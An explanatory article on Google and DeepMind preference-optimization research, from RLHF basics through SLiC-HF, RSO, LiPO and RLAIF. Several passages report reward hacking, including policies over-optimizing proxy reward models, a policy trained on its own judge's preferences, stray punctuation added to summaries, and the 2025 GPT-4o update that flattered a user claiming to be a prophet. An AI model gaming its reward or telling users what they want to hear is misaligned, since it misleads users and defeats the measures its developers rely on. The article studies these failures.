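# Google and DeepMind research on preference optimization, from SLiC-HF to BOND

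## Background: preference data, reward models and Google's research groups

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and it accounts for much of the difference between a raw text predictor and a chat assistant. Between 2023 and 2024, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published several methods for this stage. Most of them change part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI researchers had developed into its familiar form by 2022.

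### From text predictor to chat model

A pre-trained model continues text rather than answering it. Lambert (2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, replies to the same words with two sentences about Bush's time in office.

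The usual route from one to the other has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes them for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which human labelers write good responses and the model trains to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. In the second, the model produces several responses to each prompt and labelers say which they prefer. Two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, make a preference pair. A separate model, the reward model, trains on these pairs to score responses. OpenAI's pairs covered 33,000 prompts. The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the SFT model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the SFT model's parameters to make high-scoring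 answers more probable. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model and the actions are its responses.

Collecting more demonstrations would be simpler than learning from preferences, but people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also noted, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, that the imitation loss doesn't distinguish serious mistakes, such as inventing a fact, from minor ones, such as picking the wrong synonym.

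OpenAI's labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The labelers were about 40 contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of these contractors and the researchers, not to human values more broadly. A preference label is also only relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong.

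Training recipes have since grown. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs.

### The reward model and its loss

The reward model rests on an assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden score, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

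P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all preference pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

with y₊ the preferred response and y₋ the other. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1 costs 0.31; the same gap the wrong way round costs 1.31. The reward model itself is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number at the end of the response.

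The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.4 means little by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference texts averaged zero. The formula also assumes that all annotators judge quality on the same scale. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring this can bias the scores.

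In the OpenAI experiments, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs improved slowly, by about 1.1% when the comparison data doubled and about 1.8% when the model's size doubled. The scores were also biased toward longer summaries, so a policy can gain reward by writing more. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model ranked it higher only 62.6% of the time.

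### Reward against distance

A reward model has seen a limited range of responses, and its scores for anything very different are guesses. RLHF therefore penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the SFT model. Write π for the policy in training, π₀ for the reference and β for a constant that the researchers choose. The aim is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

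where the average runs over prompts x and over responses y that π produces. The second term is the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that π₀ would rarely give. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including it: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in training.

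For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. Always answering B would give a reward of 1 and a KL of log 5, or 1.61. With β = 1, the objective would be −0.61, worse than the reference policy's 0.20. The optimal policy lies in between, with each response's reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

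| Policy | Probability of B (= expected reward) | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no training | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Optimum for β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Optimum for β = 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 | 0.84 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 moves the policy from mildly favoring B to giving it almost every time. That is the desired result unless the reward model overrates B, in which case a single scoring error makes B the policy's usual answer.

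Solving the same formula for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method from Stanford, substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or over-optimization, means raising the reward model's score without improving what the score should measure. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed it by training policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, then asking labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related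 to human preference.

Human labels cost too much to trace that curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimized against the proxies. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. As d increases, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

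In these experiments, the widely used KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given KL, though Gao and colleagues thought this result might be sensitive to their settings. The gold model is a reward model from the same family as the proxies, so the gold score does not capture any errors they share.

Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The problem also occurs in deployed models. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o led it to endorse a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert links such behaviour to preference data that gives too much weight to sounding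 supportive and confident.

### Best-of-N sampling

A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy draws N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This requires more computation at the time of use, since the system generates N responses for each one it delivers. In the toy case above, best-of-4 returns B unless all four draws are A, so the probability of B rises from 0.20 to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59.

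If no two responses tie, the KL divergence of best-of-N output from the starting policy depends only on N. It equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimization, which they attributed to best-of-N searching close to the starting policy. Over-optimization also occurs with best-of-N, where the gold score follows d(a − b·d) and d is the square root of the KL. BOND, a Google DeepMind method from 2024, trains a policy to match best-of-N output in a single draw. In rejection sampling, a related method, developers fine-tune the model on the winning responses.

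### REINFORCE, PPO and the source of the data

Two policy-gradient algorithms recur in this literature. REINFORCE, from 1992, samples a response and subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward so far, from its reward. It then raises the response's probability in proportion to the difference, or lowers it if the difference is negative. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action and trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial response. It also stops rewarding changes to a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one update. This guards against destructive updates, but PPO may need to hold four models in memory at once: policy, reference, critic and reward model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that a policy starting from a good SFT model needs little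 of this protection. In their runs, PPO's limit took effect less than 5% of the time, removing it did no meaningful harm, and REINFORCE-style training beat PPO on every pairing of dataset and base model.

Online training uses newly labeled samples from the current policy. Offline training uses a fixed set of preference pairs, which may have come from a different model. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is online, DPO in its original form is offline, and researchers have since compared the two approaches. Older papers use the terms more loosely. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, call their data collection offline because they sent labelers large batches of comparisons between rounds of training.

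### The TL;DR benchmark

Several of the Google papers report results on the same task, the Reddit TL;DR summarization task that Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI assembled. Reddit users who write long posts often add a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". From about 3 million such posts, the OpenAI team kept 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and held out about 5% for validation. That leaves the 117,000 training examples cited in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) and other papers. The team also collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. Counts vary with the version of the data. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained their reward models on 92,858 pairs from the released files.

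OpenAI chose Reddit posts over the more common CNN/Daily Mail news articles because copying does too well on news. OpenAI's labelers preferred a news article's first three sentences to the reference summary. On the Reddit task, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so a reward model is unlikely to match human choices much more than 75% of the time.

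Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of that gap comes from length, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the RLHF models' scores by about 5 points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still scored about 65%. Length and the choice of judge also matter when comparing later win rates on TL;DR. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge when they reproduced OpenAI's results on open models. Zhao and colleagues used their own ranking model for most comparisons and human raters for a selected few.

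The Reddit summarization benchmark lasted because summaries are short, easy to judge and take little compute to generate. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still used it. But better thirty-word summaries are weak evidence that a method will also improve long answers, multi-step reasoning or refusals.

### Google's groups and their models

Until 2023 Google's two main AI laboratories were the Brain team, inside Google Research, and DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. On 20 April 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced their merger. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described it as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, took charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind, and promised "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" in a staff note published that day (Google DeepMind,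 2023). Google Research continued alongside it, and The Next Web reported that Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, would be chief scientist of both. Researchers in the two units also worked together. SLiC-HF, for example, has five authors at Google DeepMind and one at Google Research.

The experiments used successive generations of Google's models. SLiC-HF used T5, an open model from 2019, in sizes of 770 million and 11 billion parameters. PaLM followed in 2022, PaLM 2 in 2023 and Gemini in December 2023, but Google never released their weights. Gemma, released in February 2024, is Google's family of smaller models with downloadable weights. Outside researchers can therefore rerun experiments on T5 or Gemma, but not on PaLM or Gemini. Only the technical report for a Gemma release can show that Google used a particular method to train it; a paper that tests the method on a Gemma model does not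 establish this.

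## SLiC-HF: calibrating sequence likelihood on human preferences

SLiC-HF trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Google researchers published it in May 2023, the same month as DPO. It trains the model to make the preferred response more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin, and its calibration loss becomes zero once the pair reaches that margin.

### The original SLiC

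Sequence likelihood calibration began with a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. Most training sets have one reference text per input, so the model learns nothing directly about how other plausible texts compare with each other. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman et al., 2022) linked this weakness to a known fault of beam search, a decoding method that extends several partial outputs in parallel and returns the most probable one. A wider search finds more probable outputs, but past a certain width their quality falls. Developers usually compensated with rules that correct for length and block repeated phrases.

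Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) adds a training stage after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each training input, and a similarity function scores each one against the reference text by comparing the model's internal representations of the two. Further training then makes the more similar candidates more probable than the less similar ones. The Google team tried four losses, and the best was a rank loss, which uses only the order of two candidates. It raised average ROUGE, a measure of word and phrase overlap with the reference, by 4.27% on four summarization datasets, compared with 3.47% to 3.63% for the others. Calibrated models also kept improving as the search considered more candidates, up to the 20 tested.

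This version trains a model to resemble the reference text, so it doesn't reward the model for doing better than the reference. On the TL;DR task, OpenAI's RLHF models had already surpassed the reference summaries. SLiC-HF therefore keeps the rank loss but ranks outputs by human preference instead of similarity to the reference.

### The loss

For a prompt x, a preferred response y₊, a rejected response y₋ and a target text y_ref, the loss is

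max(0, δ − log P(y₊|x) + log P(y₋|x)) − λ log P(y_ref|x).

Here log P is the log-likelihood of a response (the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities), δ is the margin, and λ is the weight on the second term.

Suppose the preferred summary has a log-likelihood of −42 and the rejected one −41.5, so the rejected summary is about 1.6 times as probable. With δ = 1, the first term is 1 + 42 − 41.5 = 1.5. Training raises the first log-likelihood and lowers the second. Once they reach −41.2 and −42.2, the term is 1 + 41.2 − 42.2 = 0. The preferred summary is now about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one, and the pair stops affecting the model.

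The second term is the standard imitation loss on a target text. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, it keeps the policy close to the SFT model, but it does not require a copy of the SFT model in memory. The target can be the human-written reference or the best of the model's own samples. Zhao and colleagues found little difference between the two, so the method can work where no reference texts exist.

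### Where the pairs come from

The simpler variant, SLiC-HF-direct, trains directly on OpenAI's human comparisons. It needs no reward model or sampling, and takes about as much engineering as fine-tuning. Its drawback is that most of the summaries in those pairs come from OpenAI's models rather than the T5 model being trained.

The other variant, sample-and-rank, makes new pairs. The SFT model writes eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, takes the post and two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". The summaries compete in a knockout tournament of four matches, then two, then one. Each of the seven matches takes one call to the ranking model and yields one preference pair. The overall winner appears in three pairs, always as the preferred response, while a summary that loses its first match appears in only one, so training gives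 more weight to the summaries the model ranks highest.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a conventional reward model, which scores one summary at a time. It agreed with human labels on 71.34% of held-out pairs, compared with 73.23% for the ranking model. They attribute the difference to noise added by converting people's pairwise judgements into separate scores.

Sample-and-rank converged reliably. In direct training the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the human-labeled texts were too unlike what T5 would write. This is plausible because the loss compares raw log-likelihoods. A long summary from another model might start at −90 and a short one at −40. If people preferred the long one, the first term starts at 51 and keeps raising the long summary's likelihood relative to the short one's until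 the policy has closed the whole gap. The policy can probably do this easily by making long outputs more probable in general, for example by delaying the end of the summary. Two samples from the same SFT model usually start with much closer log-likelihoods.

The fix was to stop training early, at the checkpoint that the ranking model scored highest, so the published result for the direct variant still depended on that model.

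### Results on Reddit summaries

The main experiments used a 770-million-parameter T5 policy on the TL;DR task. The win rates below are the share of the policy's summaries that the ranking model ranked above the human-written reference.

| Training | Average words | Win rate against references |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.57 | 44.96% |
| Continued SFT on human-preferred summaries | 31.22 | 51.65% |
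| Continued SFT on the best of eight samples | 28.26 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.03 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sampled pairs, reward model | 38.44 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sampled pairs, ranking model | 37.96 | 86.21% |

Continued fine-tuning on the best of eight samples uses the same ranking model as the last row but trains the policy only on the winners. The gap of about 21 points suggests that training against the losers helps considerably. Drawing 64 samples instead of eight barely improved SLiC-HF (86.41%), while using an 11-billion-parameter policy raised the result to 96.10%.

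Human raters also preferred SLiC-HF. For each of 100 posts, three raters chose among the reference and the outputs of three models. They picked SLiC-HF 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the SFT and continued-SFT models 5% each. With 100 posts, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, far too small to account for SLiC-HF's lead.

In a separate test, raters compared SLiC-HF with OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model. They preferred the SLiC-HF policy 66% to 34% when the ranking model labeled its training pairs. When the reward model labeled the pairs, they preferred SLiC-HF 56% to 44%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

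SLiC-HF also needs less memory. PPO holds four models during training, all the same size in OpenAI's set-up, while SLiC-HF holds only the policy, so its weights take a quarter of the space. That figure excludes the 11-billion-parameter ranking model, which still has to be trained. SLiC-HF samples about as many summaries as PPO (800,000 against a million), but it can draw them all in parallel before training starts because they come from a fixed model.

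### How far the results support the claim

Zhao and colleagues called SLiC-HF a competitive alternative to PPO. They considered PPO hard to implement and tune correctly, so they compared their outputs with summaries that OpenAI had released instead of running PPO themselves. The two systems therefore differed in architecture, policy size and the size of the model that supplied the preferences, as well as in the training algorithm. Length also complicates the comparison. SLiC-HF raised the average summary from about 24 words to 38, and the version in the 66% result averaged 36.9 words against 33.0 for PPO. When Zhao and colleagues controlled for length, the two did about equally well, which supports calling SLiC-HF competitive with PPO but not better.

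The larger weakness is that, in the best configuration, the ranking model that labeled the training pairs also measured the win rate, so the policy was trained on the preferences of the model that judged it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), whose group overlapped heavily with the SLiC-HF team, retrained the direct variant for *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* and added a second judge, PaLM 2-L, the large version of PaLM 2. The direct variant's win rate against the references was 86.92% under the ranking model, ahead of DPO's 84.35%, but 60.54% under PaLM 2-L, well behind DPO's 67.72%. Liu and colleagues described the pattern as reward hacking. The human tests suggest that SLiC-HF's gain over SFT was real, but the win rates above 80% overstate its size.

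### RSO: a normalized loss and better samples

The rejection-sampling paper proposed two repairs, which it combined under the name RSO. The first concerns the raw log-likelihoods. Liu and colleagues divided each response's probability by the probability that the SFT policy gives it, as DPO does. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the SFT policy and γ for a scaling constant, and define

m = γ [log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))].

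At the start of training, m is zero for every pair, however long or unusual its texts, so the gap of 50 in the earlier example disappears. The normalized SLiC loss is max(0, 1 − m), and DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Both are standard losses for fitting a classifier. DPO's is the logistic regression loss, and the normalized SLiC loss is the hinge loss of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a margin.

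In practice, the two losses differ in the size of their gradients. At m = −2, a badly misranked pair, the gradient has magnitude 1 for the hinge loss and 0.88 for the logistic loss. At m = 0, the magnitudes are 1 and 0.5. At m = 2, the hinge gradient is zero, but the logistic gradient is still 0.12 and never quite reaches zero as m grows. DPO therefore keeps widening gaps that are already wide enough, which takes some training effort and can move the policy further from its starting point. *Cal-DPO* (2024) adds that the hinge loss does not require human choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO's derivation assumes.

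The other repair concerns the source of the pairs. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's SFT probability by e^(r/β), and Liu and colleagues argued that a loss meant to estimate this policy should train on samples from it. Nobody can sample from it directly, but statistical rejection sampling comes close:

1. The SFT policy draws 64 responses to a prompt.
2. The ranking model compares each with a random baseline response, and the result becomes a reward r.
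3. The algorithm accepts each response with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among those left. It repeats this until it has eight.
4. The eight form four pairs, which the ranking model labels.

With β = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the top response is always accepted, one that scores 0.5 lower is accepted 37% of the time, and one that scores 1 lower is accepted 14% of the time. The more a developer trusts the reward, the lower they can set β. A β near zero keeps only the top scorers, as best-of-N does, and a very large β gives ordinary SFT samples.

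The next table gives win rates against the reference texts for a 770-million-parameter T5 policy, as judged by PaLM 2-L. The dialogues come from a helpfulness dataset published by Anthropic.

| Loss | Task | Existing human pairs | SFT samples | RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SLiC hinge | TL;DR | 60.54% | 67.34% | 69.26% |
| Normalized hinge | TL;DR | 66.63% | 68.46% | 70.84% |
| Logistic (DPO) | TL;DR | 67.72% | 69.02% | 71.86% |
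| Original SLiC hinge | Dialogue | 15.69% | 30.66% | 32.56% |
| Normalized hinge | Dialogue | 22.89% | 35.96% | 38.58% |
| Logistic (DPO) | Dialogue | 24.01% | 39.56% | 40.98% |

On existing human pairs, normalizing, which compares the policy with its starting point, closes about 6 of the 7 points between SLiC's loss and DPO's on summaries and about 7 of the 8 on dialogue. Most of DPO's advantage there came from this comparison, and little from the logistic curve. On dialogue, the source of the pairs matters more than normalizing or the curve. Switching from other models' texts to the policy's own samples adds 13 to 16 points under every loss, which fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the trouble with direct training.

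Human raters favored RSO even more strongly, choosing summaries from RSO with the logistic loss 48% of the time, against 21% for DPO on human pairs and 10% for training on plain SFT samples. The last two methods ranked in the opposite order under PaLM 2-L, so small differences between columns deserve little weight. The raters showed no clear preference between the two losses.

Two parts of the SLiC-HF recipe mattered little. Liu and colleagues tested the imitation term at four weights from 0.5 to 500, found no significant gain, and dropped it. With eight SFT samples, the tournament raised the win rate judged by the ranking model from 88.63% to 90.69%, but the win rate judged by PaLM 2-L barely changed, from 68.51% to 68.57%. Liu and colleagues did not settle the question about PPO because they left it out of their baselines, citing their lack of expertise in RLHF.

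### LiPO: from pairs to ranked lists

A pair label records which response was preferred but not by how much. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treated preference training as ranking a whole list, a long-studied problem in web search. The normalized hinge loss and DPO are both special cases of this framework, with a list of two.

Their own method, LiPO-λ, samples eight responses and has the ranking model compare every pair. Each response's label is its average chance of beating the others. The loss is DPO's logistic loss summed over all pairs in the list, with a weight on each pair:

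weight = |2^(ψᵢ) − 2^(ψⱼ)| · |1/log(1 + rankᵢ) − 1/log(1 + rankⱼ)|.

Here ψ is a response's label, and its rank is its current position when the list is sorted by the policy's own scores. Suppose three responses have labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, while the labels in a second list run only from 0.51 to 0.49. Methods that use only the order treat the two lists alike. LiPO-λ gives the pair of top and bottom responses in the first list about 50 times the weight of the same pair in the second, where the labels indicate almost no preference. The second factor gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list.

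With the same eight responses for each method and PaLM 2-L as judge, LiPO-λ beat the reference summaries on TL;DR 68.26% of the time. The normalized hinge loss won 67.16% and DPO 67.09%, with error ranges of about a point on each. The gaps were wider on dialogue, where LiPO-λ won 47.90%, the hinge loss 42.07% and DPO 44.80%. Human raters comparing summaries from three methods picked LiPO-λ 40% of the time, DPO 19% and a list version of DPO 16%. A drawback of LiPO-λ is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list length. Liu, Qin and colleagues tested the method only offline.

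### Where the method stands now

Lambert counts SLiC-HF as the first modern method that trains directly on preferences, but says it did not catch on. DPO became widely used instead. The policies trained in the SLiC-HF, RSO and LiPO papers were all T5 models, so those experiments are not evidence that SLiC-HF was used in a Google product.

Researchers still use SLiC-HF as a baseline, and it performs poorly. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reprints results for Meta's Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares answers with a reference model's. SLiC-HF's length-corrected win rate was 33.9%, the lowest of ten methods, compared with 48.2% for DPO. All the methods trained on the same fixed set of pairs, so the result tests SLiC-HF's direct variant, not sample-and-rank, which the Google papers had already found to be stronger.

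The normalized hinge loss has lasted better. TRL, an open-source library for preference training, includes it as a setting in its DPO trainer, and switching to it takes one line of code (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The gain appears to be small. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained policies with both losses on fresh samples. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the hinge policy's summaries beat the DPO policy's 50.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

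Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) found much the same in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the hinge version had a win rate of 34.60% on AlpacaEval, and standard DPO had 34.41%. They also designed a related hinge loss, but at the usual scaling most training examples never reached its margin. The loss was therefore seldom zero and behaved much like the smooth loss it was meant to replace.

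## RLAIF: replacing human preference labels with a model's labels

SLiC-HF and RSO changed how a policy learns from preferences, but their ranking models still trained on human comparisons. In *RLAIF* (September 2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google Research kept the RLHF pipeline but used PaLM 2 instead of human annotators to label preferences. On summarization and helpful dialogue, human raters liked the resulting policies about as much as policies trained on human labels.

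Anthropic had already used AI feedback in Constitutional AI in 2022. In that method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, then trains on the revisions. Next, a model chooses the better response in each of many pairs, and those choices train a reward model. Anthropic mixed these AI labels with human ones without comparing the two, and the Google team ran that comparison.

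The first version of the paper covered only summarization. It left open whether the result would hold on other tasks, what the labels cost, whether a labeler no larger than the policy would work, and whether a prompted model could assign rewards directly. The later version, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, adds two dialogue tasks and addresses all four questions with experiments or estimates.

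### How PaLM 2 labels a pair

The labeler is an off-the-shelf PaLM 2 model that has been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. Its prompt contains a preamble describing the task, optional worked examples, the Reddit post with two candidate summaries, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". The preamble has a short version, which asks which summary is better, and a detailed version, which is written like instructions for human raters and defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

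The system reads the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens "1" and "2" after the end of the prompt, rather than a written verdict. It rescales these probabilities to sum to one, which gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other. The label therefore also records how strongly the model prefers one summary.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, takes two calls. The first prompt asks the model to consider each quality and explain which summary is better. The second prompt contains the original prompt, the model's explanation and the usual ending, and the system reads the token probabilities at the end of this prompt.

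Language models also tend to favor a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this by showing each pair in both orders and counting how often the model chose the same position twice. PaLM 2 L (large) did so for 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 S (small) for 21% and PaLM 2 XS (extra small) for 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always picked the first summary, and the smaller two nearly always picked the second.

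RLAIF reduces position bias by labeling each pair of summaries in both orders and averaging the two labels. Suppose the model gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The averaged label is 0.6. If the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever summary comes first, the average always favors the same summary as an unbiased label would, but it understates the margin. In this example, the unbiased label would be about 0.66. A strongly biased labeler therefore produces labels close to 0.5, which carry little information.

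The prompt mattered less than the size of the model. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label on 76.1% of pairs with the short preamble and on 78.0% with the detailed preamble and chain-of-thought. Agreement was 73.8% for PaLM 2 S and 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS. Worked examples did not help on summaries, and sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was. The best prompt varied by task. For harmless dialogue, the team used the short preamble with two examples and asked the model to pick the more *harmful* reply.

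Lee and colleagues compared the labeler's 78.0% agreement with human preferences to the 73% to 77% agreement that OpenAI had measured among people on this task. The comparison favors the labeler, because the test kept only pairs on which the human annotators had been confident, and those pairs are presumably easier.

### From soft labels to a policy

A reward model then trains on the labels. If p is the soft label for response A, and Δ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss on the pair is

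−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

With p = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry loss from ordinary RLHF, which always falls a little further as the gap Δ widens. With p = 0.6, the loss is lowest at Δ = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so two responses that are nearly tied in the labels also get similar scores.

Lee and colleagues trained the human-feedback reward model on the same pairs of responses as the AI-feedback one, but with the original human labels, so the comparison is fairly clean. All the reward models and policies were PaLM 2 XS. They then trained each policy using REINFORCE with a learned baseline, weighting the reward at 0.95 and the KL penalty at 0.05. To choose the final policy, they took four high-reward checkpoints, used a language model to compare each one's responses with the SFT model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. They also removed stray periods and spaces from the ends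 of summaries, which both kinds of policy had learned to add, possibly through reward hacking.

### Human labels against AI labels

Human raters ranked the different policies' responses to about 2,000 prompts across all the experiments, with three raters per prompt. To correct for length, Lee and colleagues also fitted a regression of the outcome on the ratio of the two responses' lengths and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length.

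| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The difference between the two methods' win rates over SFT was not statistically significant, and neither were the head-to-head results. Length explains about half of the advantage over SFT on summaries, equally for both methods. The RLHF summaries sometimes included plausible details that were not in the post, while the RLAIF summaries were sometimes less coherent or grammatical.

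For harmless dialogue, raters labelled each reply harmless or harmful instead of ranking pairs, because many pairs were equally safe. RLAIF's replies were harmless 88% of the time, RLHF's 76% and the SFT model's 64%. RLAIF's lead over both was statistically significant, and correcting for length widened it slightly. This is the only task on which AI labels did better than human ones. But the harmless rate does not measure whether a reply is useful or evasive, so a policy that declined more often would also score well.

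The accuracy of the reward models did not predict these results. The model trained on human labels matched held-out human choices more often on all three tasks (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries and 72.1% against 69.7% on harmless dialogue), but it did not produce the better policy on any of them. Likewise, labels from the short prompt gave a more accurate reward model than labels from the detailed chain-of-thought prompt (77.9% against 74.2%), but raters preferred the policy trained on the detailed labels 59% of the time. The human-feedback model's higher accuracy is partly explained by the held-out labels, which come from the same source as its training data, and this advantage may not carry over to new responses.

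Combining human and AI labels did not help. The policy trained with a reward model that used both beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference small enough to be noise.

### Cost, small labelers and direct RLAIF

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's prices at the time, although PaLM 2 did the labeling. It covers about 830 tokens of input and 61 of explanation, counted twice because the model sees each pair in both orders. They based the human figure on Google Cloud's annotation rates and an average of 304 words to read. Labeling the 92,000 comparisons in the summarization data would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with human annotators. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model.

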